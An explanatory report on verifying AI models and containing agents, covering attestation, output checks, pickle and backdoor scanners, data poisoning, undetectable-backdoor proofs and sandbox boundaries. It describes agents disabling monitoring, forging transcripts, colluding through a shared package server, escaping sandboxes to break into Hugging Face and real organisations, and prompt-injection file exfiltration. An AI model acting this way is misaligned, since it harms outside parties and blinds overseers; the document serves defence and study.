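In simulations with a 500-million-parameter model, SILK increased the time needed to read the weights by 0.41%, compared with 1.95% for a conventional method. Across the models tested, hiding the check data increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.4% on average. Both increases are small, but SILK requires a new kind of chip, so it cannot protect the GPUs that firms already use.

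Running the model a second time on another machine, with its own copy of the weights, would catch changes that none of these methods covers. But it would double the computation required, unless the firm repeats only some runs.

### Checking outputs from outside

Repeating runs also helps when a customer cannot inspect the server. If a company offers an open-weight model as an online service, the customer can run the same model on the same prompt and compare the results. However, two honest runs on different GPUs can differ slightly because of rounding, so comparing cryptographic hashes of the model's internal values would reject many honest runs.

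*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the largest internal values, which rounding affects least. In 2,000 test queries, the exponent (the part of a stored number that sets its scale) matched exactly for 99.2% of the 64 largest values and 91.5% of all 4,096.

For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and finds a polynomial that passes through them. It stores only the coefficients, which take up 258 bytes, while all the values for those tokens would take up about 262,000. The customer runs the model over the finished text and checks whether its own largest values lie close enough to the polynomial. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once.

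In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But its record shows only how the approved model responds to the text, not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could generate the text with an altered model, then run the approved model over it once to produce a valid record. To prevent this, the customer would also have to check that the approved model was likely to choose those tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies output checks to a different threat, in which someone who controls the server smuggles the model's weights out.

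A customer can recheck a random sample of outputs instead of all of them. If 1% of outputs are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one false output, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. This assumes that the check recognises every false output and that the provider cannot predict which outputs the customer will choose. The provider therefore has to commit to a record of every output before the customer chooses. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival countries could monitor each other's AI, applies this idea to whole data centres. Devices on the network cables would hash all passing traffic and send only the hashes to the other country. That country could later demand a random sample of the original data for inspection in a sealed facility, where computers could repeat the work.

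Random checks work well against a provider that swaps models to save money, because it has to cheat on many outputs to save much. They are much weaker against an attacker who needs only one false output. If one output in 10,000 is false, about 30,000 checks are needed for a 95% chance of catching one. If only one of a million outputs is a fraudulent payment request, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

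Using zero-knowledge proofs, a provider could publish a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, then attach to every output a proof that those weights produced it. The customer could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's hardware, so this would also work for models with secret weights.

Ong and colleagues judged in 2025 that these methods were either too restrictive or too computationally demanding to use in practice with large language models. One system they discuss, zkLLM from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, whereas a GPU takes seconds at most to do the calculation itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup to adopt if they mature.

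### Airlock: a separate machine for the supervisor

These checks can show that the right model is running, but that model may still misbehave and try to hide it. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits which found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. An agent can do this if it takes over the operating system that its supervisor runs on.

Airlock puts the agent and its supervisor in two confidential virtual machines, which the hardware isolates from each other and from the host computer. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. Every file and network request goes to the supervisor's machine, which runs an adapted version of NVIDIA's OpenShell and checks the request against the policy. The supervisor's machine also holds the real passwords and access keys. The agent receives fake ones, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests.

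If the office agent took over its entire virtual machine, it would still have to ask the supervisor to contact the bank. Taking over the host as well should not help it, because the host cannot read or change the supervisor's memory.

Airlock also keeps a log of the agent's file and network activity. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old record breaks the chain. An attacker who controlled the supervisor's machine could still recompute all the later hashes, so Airlock copies the records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored its record.

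An attacker who later took over the supervisor's machine could add false records but could not change the stored ones. The last few seconds of records might be missing, including internet address lookups like those through which Claude Code leaked its keys in the ping attack. The log also omits much of the detail. For example, it could show that the office agent contacted the bank, but not which account it asked the bank to pay.

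Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each. The average time per task rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4 with Airlock and to 95.0 with the log. Large transfers between the two virtual machines ran at less than half the normal speed, but this made little difference because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model.

These results provide little evidence about security. Airlock uses Arm's design for confidential virtual machines, but no processor with the necessary features was on sale when the researchers built it. They emulated those features in software, so the experiments measured speed and basic function but could not test the hardware isolation. The supervisor's machine also runs a full Linux kernel, which the researchers assume an attacker cannot compromise through the agent's requests. The agent can reach only a small part of that software, but this is a much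 weaker basis for trust than a formally verified hypervisor.

### Attacks with physical access

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, as manufacturers of trusted execution environments generally do. In 2025, researchers published several such attacks, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The attacker puts a small circuit board between the processor and its memory chips, then records or redirects the encrypted data that passes through. The equipment is cheap for a hardware attack.

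Encryption does not fully prevent this. To keep large memories fast, these processors always encrypt a given value at a given address in the same way. Someone who watches the memory long enough can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. In some of the attacks, the researchers recovered keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker could run an altered model on an unprotected computer and still send the firm a convincing report, until the manufacturer cancelled the key.

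Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. That answer is reasonable for a firm that trusts its cloud provider to guard the building and mainly fears other customers or remote attackers, but poor for one that wants attestation because it does not trust the server's owner, who can open the machine at any time.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* draws the same conclusion for rival countries and does not rely on trusted execution environments. It assumes each side will trust only chips made in its own country, and adds guards, cameras and random inspections to make sure nobody has tampered with the equipment. Those precautions may be worth the cost for a treaty, but they are far more than a small firm could demand from the company that rents it a server.

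## Can tampering be found if it happened before the model was approved?

A hash can show that the office agent's model has not changed since the firm approved it, but not that the model was sound at the time. If an attacker tampered with it before approval, every later check will confirm only that the server is still running the same corrupted version.

An attacker can hide tampering in three parts of a model. The file may contain code that runs when the firm loads it. The computation graph, which lists the model's operations and their order, may include an extra branch. The weights may contain a backdoor. Static analysis works fairly well on code, because an analyst can search for dangerous functions by name. It works less well on the graph, where an analyst can see every operation but may not know its purpose, and worst on the weights, which are only numbers.

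### Code inside the model file

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object when it loads the file. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it. Ordinary models need such calls to rebuild their parts, but an attacker can use them to run any command on the computer. The command runs as soon as the firm loads the model, before the agent reads any invoices.

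*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but that count included older repositories, so the two figures do not measure a decline.

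Scanners read the instructions without running them. Most compare the functions a file fetches with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. Qin and colleagues tested three such scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The last two columns cover only files the scanner could read.

| Scanner | Basis for its verdict | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
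|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | How the file uses each function | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The miss rates understate how many malicious files the older scanners failed to catch, because they leave out files the scanners couldn't read. ModelScan passed seven malicious files and its miss rate was 8.4%, which means it read about 83 and must have failed to read around nine others. All three older scanners failed to read seven files whose packaging hid the instructions from them but not from the software that loads models. A firm should therefore treat an unreadable file as a failed check.

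Lists also miss indirect attacks. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a registry. Qin and colleagues wrote two files that first change the registry, so that a harmless-looking number refers to the function that runs commands. ModelScan scanned both files and flagged neither. In Kellas and colleagues' tests, it missed 9 of 84 malicious models, 5 of which used functions that were not on its list.

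DITTO traces what the file does with each suspicious function and asks a language model whether this looks malicious. Its results depend on the language model. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were demonstrations that would have done no real harm. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model, and Qin and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of this.

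A restricted loader is safer than a scanner because it carries out only the instructions on its permitted list. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, includes one. It stopped all 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' tests but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. Their own loader, PickleBall, analyses the source code of the library that produced the model to find which functions a genuine model needs, then permits only those while the model loads. PickleBall also stopped every malicious model, and it refused 51 harmless ones. An attacker might still be able to combine permitted functions into an attack, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no case of this.

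The simplest remedy is to store the weights in a format that holds only data, such as SafeTensors, so there is no code to scan for. The firm has to make sure it loads the SafeTensors file, because many repositories keep a pickle copy beside it. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings.

### An extra branch in the computation graph

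Kellas and colleagues say attackers could, in certain settings, abuse operations that some model formats allow, such as ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, although nobody had reported a real attack. An attacker can also change a model's decisions using only ordinary arithmetic.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a branch that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the branch overrides the model's decision. The company can then charge applicants for changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the application contains a valid signature.

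Testing will not reveal this branch, because the bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered model and the original disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property black-box undetectability, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two models apart by submitting inputs and reading outputs. Their proof covers any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Digital signatures already depend on this assumption.

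An analyst who reads the graph has a better chance of finding the branch, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. If the developer has published the model's intended design, the bank can compare the graph with that design and ask about anything extra. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that a neural network only four layers deep can carry out some signature checks, so the branch could look like a normal part of the model, and the analyst might find it without working out what it is for.

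### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a model's weights just by publishing documents and waiting for a developer to train on them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

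"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

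Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. This experiment is good evidence against that assumption, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters. But producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than making a fraudulent payment. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

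*SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that cause an agent to make a hidden tool call when a trigger is present, while still giving the user its usual reply. If the office agent had such a backdoor, a trigger phrase in an invoice could make it email the firm's bank statements to a stranger and report only that it had filed the invoice. A gate that checks only payments would not stop the email.

### What scanners for weights can find

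Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

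The scanner was less reliable when the output varied. In six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. Hidden tool calls would probably vary too, since each could contain different details.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding prompts similar to the one that triggers a backdoor. One of the test models has a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". These prompts did not trigger the backdoor, but they would give a reviewer a hint. The method may do worse when the trigger is a random string, which has no related phrases.

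Other detectors work only once the trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal values to detect when a backdoor is about to act. In controlled tests, they gave a triggered run a higher score than a normal one over 99% of the time. They could be useful as run-time monitors, but they cannot help the firm decide whether to approve the model.

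Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could plant a trigger rule that nobody else can work out. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set of examples $S$ according to this rule and trains a model on them. Let $B$ be a test of whether the model's backdoor responds to an input. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

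is a program that has learned the rule from examples. If the backdoor works reliably, $h_S$ agrees with $V$ on nearly all inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could repeat the training and obtain a similar program. It also follows that an attacker cannot plant a rule this way if no efficient method can learn it. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this argument. A simple secret rule was possible both to plant and to reconstruct, while a cryptographically hard one was possible to do neither with.

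This result does little to help the firm before approval, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. An investigator might collect some after an attack, but a firm testing a new model would have none. The proof also covers only attackers who influence training through the labels of the examples, not those who edit the weights or choose the random numbers used in training.

### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

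Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown how much an attacker can do with those random numbers. Their stronger result concerns white-box undetectability, where the defender can examine the weights, the design and the training data. Let $h$ be a network from honest training and $\tilde{h}$ one from the attacker's version. For every efficient detector $D$, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[D(h) = \text{alarm}] - \Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = \text{alarm}]\big|$$

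is negligible. A detector that catches the backdoored networks must therefore raise false alarms on clean ones almost as often.

The main proof covers networks with one hidden layer of the form

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer picks each $g_i$ at random and adjusts only the weights $w_i$. The attacker instead uses a secret key $k$ to pick vectors $g_i$ that look random but make every $g_i \cdot k$ very close to a whole number plus a half. Since $\cos(2\pi(z + \tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi z)$, adding $k$ to an input reverses the sign of every term and so reverses the decision. Telling these vectors from random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar proof for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding certain faint patterns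 in noisy data.

A weakness of the construction is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and learn the key. But the construction needs no false training data and no change to the training program, so even a developer who proved that it had run the agreed program on the agreed data could have planted the backdoor.

The theorem also limits network verification. Suppose a training method always produced robust networks, and a fast verifier could prove them robust. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in such networks, a sound verifier would have to reject the backdoored ones. Because it would accept the clean networks and reject the backdoored ones, it would be a detector, which the theorem rules out. Any fast and sound verifier would therefore have to reject nearly all the clean networks as well.

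None of this proves that an attacker could hide such a backdoor in the office agent's model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proofs need a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, which a trained language model does not have. Other researchers have extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does but remains impractical. Newer work, including *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), aims at deeper networks. For now, the theorem rules out an efficient scanner that works on every network, but a scanner could still work on the models that firms use.

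### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing your hands removes germs that you cannot see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison for methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it. They illustrate the idea with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, pick a random number $u$ and compute

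$$(x + u) + (y - u),$$

using $P$ for each of the three steps. Every step now involves a random number, so an error at the original pair $(x, y)$ no longer matters. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same approach provably works on a model if the correct answers lie close to a simple mathematical function, such as a linear function or a polynomial. It needs no access to the weights and no assumptions about the model that the user cannot check. But nobody knows a simple function that determines whether an invoice is genuine, so this method does not work for the office agent.

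Another defence runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This can neutralise a backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the firm will add can make the backdoor respond to larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers for everything near a chosen input.

The firm could also train the model a little more on clean data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, this gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor, however, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but does not change under ordinary further training.

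### Auditing the data and the training

Since no inspection of the finished model is conclusive, some researchers want to check how the developer made it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, concluded that nobody can test a model against every possible trigger. It recommended monitoring the system in use and making attacks that use triggers hard to carry out.

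Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make the fuller case for auditing. They want developers to filter poisoned material out of training data and record what data they used and where it came from. Developers would also control who can change the training systems, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and sign the model at each stage of training. The signatures would reveal whether someone had swapped the model partway through. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend testing the finished model and monitoring it in use, because they accept that developers may never be certain of its integrity.

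Records help most when someone already suspects a source. If a website turns out to contain poisoned pages, a developer with good records can identify which models trained on them. Finding poisoned pages without a suspected source is much harder. An auditor who read one in every 10,000 documents, chosen at random, would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones.

Filters can also miss poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, the model being trained inferred the trigger and the harmful behaviour from related examples, though neither appeared in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about the later stages of training, which mostly use private data. An outsider would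 find that data hard to reach, but an employee could study the filters and write examples that pass them.

They worry less about direct changes to the weights, which they expect developers to notice by comparing saved copies of the model and its error rates. That expectation is reasonable for crude damage, such as deleted weights or added noise. But these checks would not reveal the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues planted through the random numbers, because there would be no clean copy to compare and the error rates would look normal.

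Closing that route requires preventing the developer from choosing the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, or that several servers could generate them together, which is secure as long as at least one server is honest. The developer would then prove cryptographically that it had used those numbers and the agreed program and data. This proof takes far more computation than the training itself. The method also works only if the customer can specify the program and data, but most customers pay a developer to make those choices.

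A firm that downloads an open-weight model can check even less, because developers seldom publish all their training data. It can verify the developer's signature and choose a file format that can't carry executable code. It has to rely on the developer, or an outside auditor the developer has given access, to audit the training.

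## Does every action pass through the boundary that was checked?

Audits cannot rule out a backdoor in the office agent's model, so the firm may have to assume the model is hostile and rely on the boundary around it. Every proof about such a boundary assumes complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that nothing gets past the monitor unchecked. The assumption can fail in at least five ways:

- A permitted service reaches further than intended. The agent may contact only a server that supplies software, but that server can contact the whole internet.
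- Information leaks through a side channel, a route that nobody designed for communication. Two agents cannot send each other messages, but each can see which files the other has downloaded.
- There is a flaw beneath the checked layer. The payment program is correct, but a bug in the operating system lets the agent replace it.
- A setting is wrong. The policy forbids internet access, but someone left it on.
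- The world changes between the check and the action. An employee withdraws an approval just after the payment program has checked it.

All five appeared in incidents or experiments in 2026.

### The package server at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran each agent in its own container, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct route to the internet, so OpenAI let them fetch the software packages they needed to install from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory.

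According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory on 8 July to reach the internet through that server. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

A proof that the containers could contact only the package server would have remained true throughout. But the assumption of effect exclusivity would have been false, because the model of the system would have recorded "fetched a package" whatever the server did next. Extending the proof to the server's software would take a lot of work. It would be simpler to cut the server off from the internet and have staff copy approved packages onto it, although the agents could then install only those packages.

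OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs had already reached the internet through the server, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the server failed under the agents' traffic, and the staff who investigated found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found a new route the next day.

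Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only after another internal alert on 19 July. The June alarm was correct, but it prevented nothing because the monitor could only report, and the people who read the report let the test continue.

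### Approved destinations and delayed effects

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a smaller failure of the same kind. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine whose network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to function. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to that service under an attacker's account. The filter allowed such uploads because it checked the destination, which was on its list of permitted addresses.

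Proving that the filter enforced its policy would not have helped, because the policy specified only destinations, while the harm depended on whose account received the files. Anthropic now treats approving a destination as permission to do everything the destination offers. Its new filter passes only requests that carry the credential issued to that virtual machine. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, also distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it may do there. In its example, an agent's owners had limited which booking service it could call but not whose gym reservation it could act on.

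Approved sources can cause the same problem. In October 2026, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, described an attack that escaped the sandbox ChatGPT uses to display small web programs. The page outside the sandbox accepted scripts from only a few approved sites, but one of those sites could pass on an attacker's code. OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability.

An action that is harmless inside the sandbox can also take effect outside it later. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that its programming agent, by default, can change most files in a project but cannot use the network. If the agent altered a tool stored in the project folder, the user's editor might later run that tool outside the sandbox. Checking individual steps against a policy would show only a permitted file change. To cover this case, a proof would have to include every program that later uses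 the folder.

### Agents that found each other

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI.

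The agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to send messages this way. Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so an agent could notice what others were fetching even before anyone had written a message. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked an earlier way of leaving notes on the server, but the agents had found another by 8 July. Giving each agent its own copy of the server would have closed the channel, but would have required some additional computing and storage.

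The hypervisor proofs establish noninterference, a property that would forbid such a channel. But to prove it for the containers, engineers would have had to list the server's replies as a permitted flow, and the proof would then have succeeded with the channel still open. Writing the proof might still have been useful, because someone would have had to write down that every agent could observe what the others did on the server.

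DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, is another channel that is easy to overlook. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS to contact an outside chatbot. The ping attack on Claude Code also used DNS.

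Green also worries about agents that nobody intended to isolate from one another. Willison quotes his observation that agents in separate sandboxes changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store. If personal agents that share email and documents did the same, an instruction could spread from one to the next like a computer worm. No sandbox would stop this, because the office agent has to read email from other firms, and their agents may have written some of it. Labels that mark outside text as untrusted are a more promising defence.

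The agents also tampered with the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful forgeries, in which an agent ran one command and made the transcript show another. All the forgeries they saw were small. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to see how they had solved each task. A run-time monitor that relies on such a transcript could approve a command that never ran. It needs a record the agent cannot write to, such as Airlock's external log.

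The transcripts in the investigation were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Their data was also missing some of the activity, and the investigation's scope did not include confirming OpenAI's own report.

### Flaws beneath the checked layer

On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their containers. One then tried to reach the internet. Network controls outside the machine blocked it until it found a way through the package server.

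A proved hypervisor would not have prevented the takeover, because the boundary that failed was inside the virtual machine, between the containers and their host system. The hypervisor could have kept the agents from reading other virtual machines' memory. But if the firm's payment program had been running in the same virtual machine as the agents, the proof about that program would have been worthless.

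A separate virtual machine for each agent might be a stronger boundary, but an off-the-shelf one cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills, according to Trail of Bits, a security company that tested this with a model called GPT 5.6-Cyber. It concluded that too much of the software is open to attack (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Even support for a display adds code that an agent can exploit.

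A proof would help most in this case. With a proved core like SeKVM's, a bug in the display software would not expose other customers' memory. But the untrusted part of SeKVM also operates devices such as network cards, so an agent that took it over might still get onto the internet.

### A missing boundary at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. According to the results Willison quotes, Anthropic found three incidents, across six of 141,006 runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the internet available. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In one case it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

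Claude did not have to escape the isolation software. Even a perfect proof of that software would not have helped, because such proofs assume the settings are correct. A policy prover like OpenShell's could have caught the configuration error, but only if someone had given it the settings actually in use and a maximum policy that ruled out internet access. An easier check would have been to try contacting an outside address from inside the test environment before each run.

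### Between the check and the action

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but it used to load settings from the folder before they answered. This allowed attacks to run before the user had answered, and Anthropic received three reports of such attacks between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the answer before loading the settings.

The opposite problem is a check that comes too early. Suppose an employee approves an invoice, the payment program confirms the approval, and the employee withdraws the approval just before the money leaves. Ferrando's proof about gates assumes that nothing relevant changes between the check and the action. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (September 2026), Zheng, Long and colleagues measured what happens when that assumption is false.

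The experiment used 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. Most trials included a change just before the operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe, such as a withdrawn permission, while others were harmless, such as an updated audit note. The table shows unsafe actions as a share of all 3,520 trials per method, and blocked actions as a share of the 1,600 trials with a harmless change.

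| Method | Unsafe actions carried out | Actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check, then act in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Block if anything has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if this record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Check the conditions as part of the action | 0% | 0% |
| Check permission in another system, and the other conditions as part of the action | 9.1% | 0% |

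The separate check did no better than no check because the researchers timed every change to fall in the gap. When other programs made changes at random moments, the separate check let through unsafe actions in at most 0.2% of attempts, and the check of permissions in another system did so in at most 0.5%. These low rates are reassuring for accidental changes, but less so if an attacker can choose the moment.

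Checking the conditions as part of the action is the best method in the table. For the office agent, a single database operation would mark an invoice as paid only if its status is still "approved". If the employee has already withdrawn the approval, the operation changes nothing.

However, this method checks only the conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues also tried five dangerous changes that their conditions did not mention, and the method let all five through in every trial. In one, another program started using a file after the agent had decided to delete it. They then added a condition that the file must not be in use, but the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials when the other program was registering its use at the same moment. The deletion stopped only when both programs had to lock the same record before acting. Complete mediation therefore has to cover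 every program that can change the facts a rule depends on, as well as the agent.

A check can also fail if it relies on the model to report what the agent saw. One method compares a record's current version number with its number when the agent read it. No unsafe actions got through when the software had stored the earlier number, but they got through in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied it, because models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

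An actual bank payment is harder to protect than a database record, because the approval and the money are in different systems. For these cases, Zheng and colleagues suggest tying the permission to the action, for example with a token that the system checks when it acts. Their experiments used fairly small open-weight models and artificial workloads, so the percentages do not estimate how often real agents make such errors.

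### Bad sandboxes or too much code?

Security specialists disagree about what the July incident shows. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a company in this market, argues that many sandboxes are badly built and that a properly configured one would have made the outcome very different. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks that even an open-weight model from 2025 could have escaped this way, and that the story is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better.

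NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* illustrates what this side means by proper engineering. It requires developers to block connections to arbitrary sites, changes to files outside the workspace, and changes to any settings file. It also recommends separate kernels and keeping passwords and keys away from the agent. The rules are sensible, but OpenAI already blocked direct connections to the internet, so the rule about connections would have helped only if OpenAI had applied it to the package server too.

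Trail of Bits, by contrast, found the virtual machine, a common recommendation, inadequate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls. CyberScoop reports that the internal model behind most of the attack was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. This supports the researchers' concern, because other developers could presumably train a similar model without going far beyond that scale.

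Green, who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, recounts facts that support both sides. The agents found a chain of previously unknown flaws in the package server, which patching promptly would not have fixed in advance. But OpenAI's staff took no action when they saw an agent using the message board in May, and they later rebuilt the server without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

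The July incident fits the first side's account better. A shared server with a route to the internet was a weak design, and a better one would have stopped this attack without new science. That doesn't show that good engineering with ordinary parts will be enough against later models. The Trail of Bits result gives reason to doubt those parts, but it concerns off-the-shelf virtual machines and does not show that a stripped-down or formally verified one would fail.

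### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic matches the boundary to the product and its users. On claude.ai, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor sandbox that lasts for one session. Claude Code works on developers' computers, where the operating system limits its changes to one folder and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork is for people who may not understand commands, so its code runs in a full virtual machine and the user's passwords stay outside it.

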